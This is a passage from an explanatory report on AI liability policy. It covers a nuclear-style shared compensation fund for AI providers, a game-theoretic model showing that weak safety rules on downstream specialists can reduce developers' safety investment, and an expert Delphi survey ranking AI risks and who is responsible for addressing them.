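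The United States has a somewhat different system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which provides money in layers:

| Source of money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Private insurance for the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Payments from the operators of all large reactors after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, roughly $15 billion in total |
| Further compensation, if Congress approves it | Not fixed |

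The middle layer is the most interesting for AI because operators pay into it only after an accident, so nobody has to estimate the accident's probability in advance, as an insurer must. If 20 model providers each carried $500 million of insurance and agreed to contribute up to $250 million after an accident at any of them, up to $5.5 billion would be available for one disaster.

Sharing losses also gives companies a reason to watch each other. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and spreads lessons from accidents. An AI fund could similarly require its members to accept inspections, share lessons from accidents, and give prompt warning of newly discovered faults.

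But a shared fund can weaken each member's incentive to be careful. If one of the 20 providers caused a $3 billion accident, its insurer would pay $500 million and the members would split the other $2.5 billion equally. The provider at fault would contribute only $125 million, about 4% of the loss. The fund could counter this by charging more to members that broke safety rules.

The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it first appears. Several companies may operate parts of an AI product, whereas a nuclear plant has one operator, and no instrument can detect a wrongly refused lease the way instruments can detect a release of radiation. A workable fund would probably have to name the model provider as the party that pays and start with deaths, injuries and serious property damage from the most advanced models, so it would pay the tenant nothing.

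Compulsory cover also does not guarantee enough money for compensation. Japan required ¥120 billion of financial security for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Compensation after the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, over 80 times that amount, and the government had to support the operator.

### When a weak safety rule makes products less safe

A rule that makes one company responsible for a risk can change what the others do. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by Benjamin Laufer in Fast Company Middle East, gives the example of a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but places no duty on suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must inspect the ingredients.

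Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem with a mathematical model, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published. It has two kinds of player. A general-purpose developer builds the technology, and one or more specialists adapt it for a market such as medicine or law. They move in this order:

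1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer decides whether to take part and how much to invest in safety and performance.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides whether to take part and how much to add.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue.

The March 2025 draft of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* includes a simpler version in which the companies invest only in safety. Let β₀ be the level of safety the developer reaches and β₁ the level of safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the developer gets a share δ of that revenue. The parameters c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company.

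- Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. With no rule, the specialist adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to the safety level it receives, and the developer, anticipating this, invests δr/(2c₀). If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

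Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer then stops investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 even without its help. The developer gets half the revenue at no cost, for a profit of 0.2, whereas continuing to invest would give it only 0.1875. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market.

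| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.4 for the developer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.1650 | 0.2625 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

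The specialist adds 0.15 more than before, but the developer adds 0.25 less. With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist has no effect below 0.375, makes the product less safe between 0.375 and 0.5, and makes it safer somewhat above 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule for the specialist will make the product less safe however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share, while a rule for the developer alone never will.

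In the last row, both companies are safer and richer than with no rule. Promises to invest more could not achieve this without the rule to make them credible, because the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking its promise.

The model treats safety as a single number that everyone can observe, but a real product could meet any minimum safety level and still have a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for. It also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that real fine-tuning can reduce it. Finally, the model has only one developer, whereas a real developer that stopped investing in safety might lose its customers to a competitor.

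The result also depends on how easily a specialist can do the developer's work. If only the developer can repair a fault, c₁ is very high, and the developer may have to invest to keep the specialist in business. The companies' profits don't reflect harm to outsiders unless it affects revenue. Strict liability would give the developer another reason to keep investing, which suggests that it could offset some of the damage from a badly placed safety rule.

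Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model is still a good reason to be careful with rules that put most of the work on product companies, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems built on models without systemic risk. If the Act's rules for those systems demand less than companies would have done anyway, some model providers might do less.

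### What 272 experts thought

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a three-round Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and may then change their own.

The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues note that the parties most responsible for addressing the risks have a weaker incentive to act because others are more exposed.

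The experts also rated each risk's severity from 1 to 5, assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers tied for the highest average score, 3.49. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

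These figures measure opinion, so a high rating for developers shows that the experts expected them to act, not that any law requires it or that making them pay would prevent more harm. Many of the experts are also study authors, although the core research team did the analysis and reported individual answers only in aggregate.

The study's definition of responsibility covers who can address a risk, who should address it, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. These can be different parties, as in the dispute between Cass and NEDA over the Tessa chatbot. An expert who rated developers as highly responsible may have meant that only developers can repair a model, or that they should answer for everything built on it. The first view supports giving developers duties to test and repair their models, while the second is much closer to strict liability.
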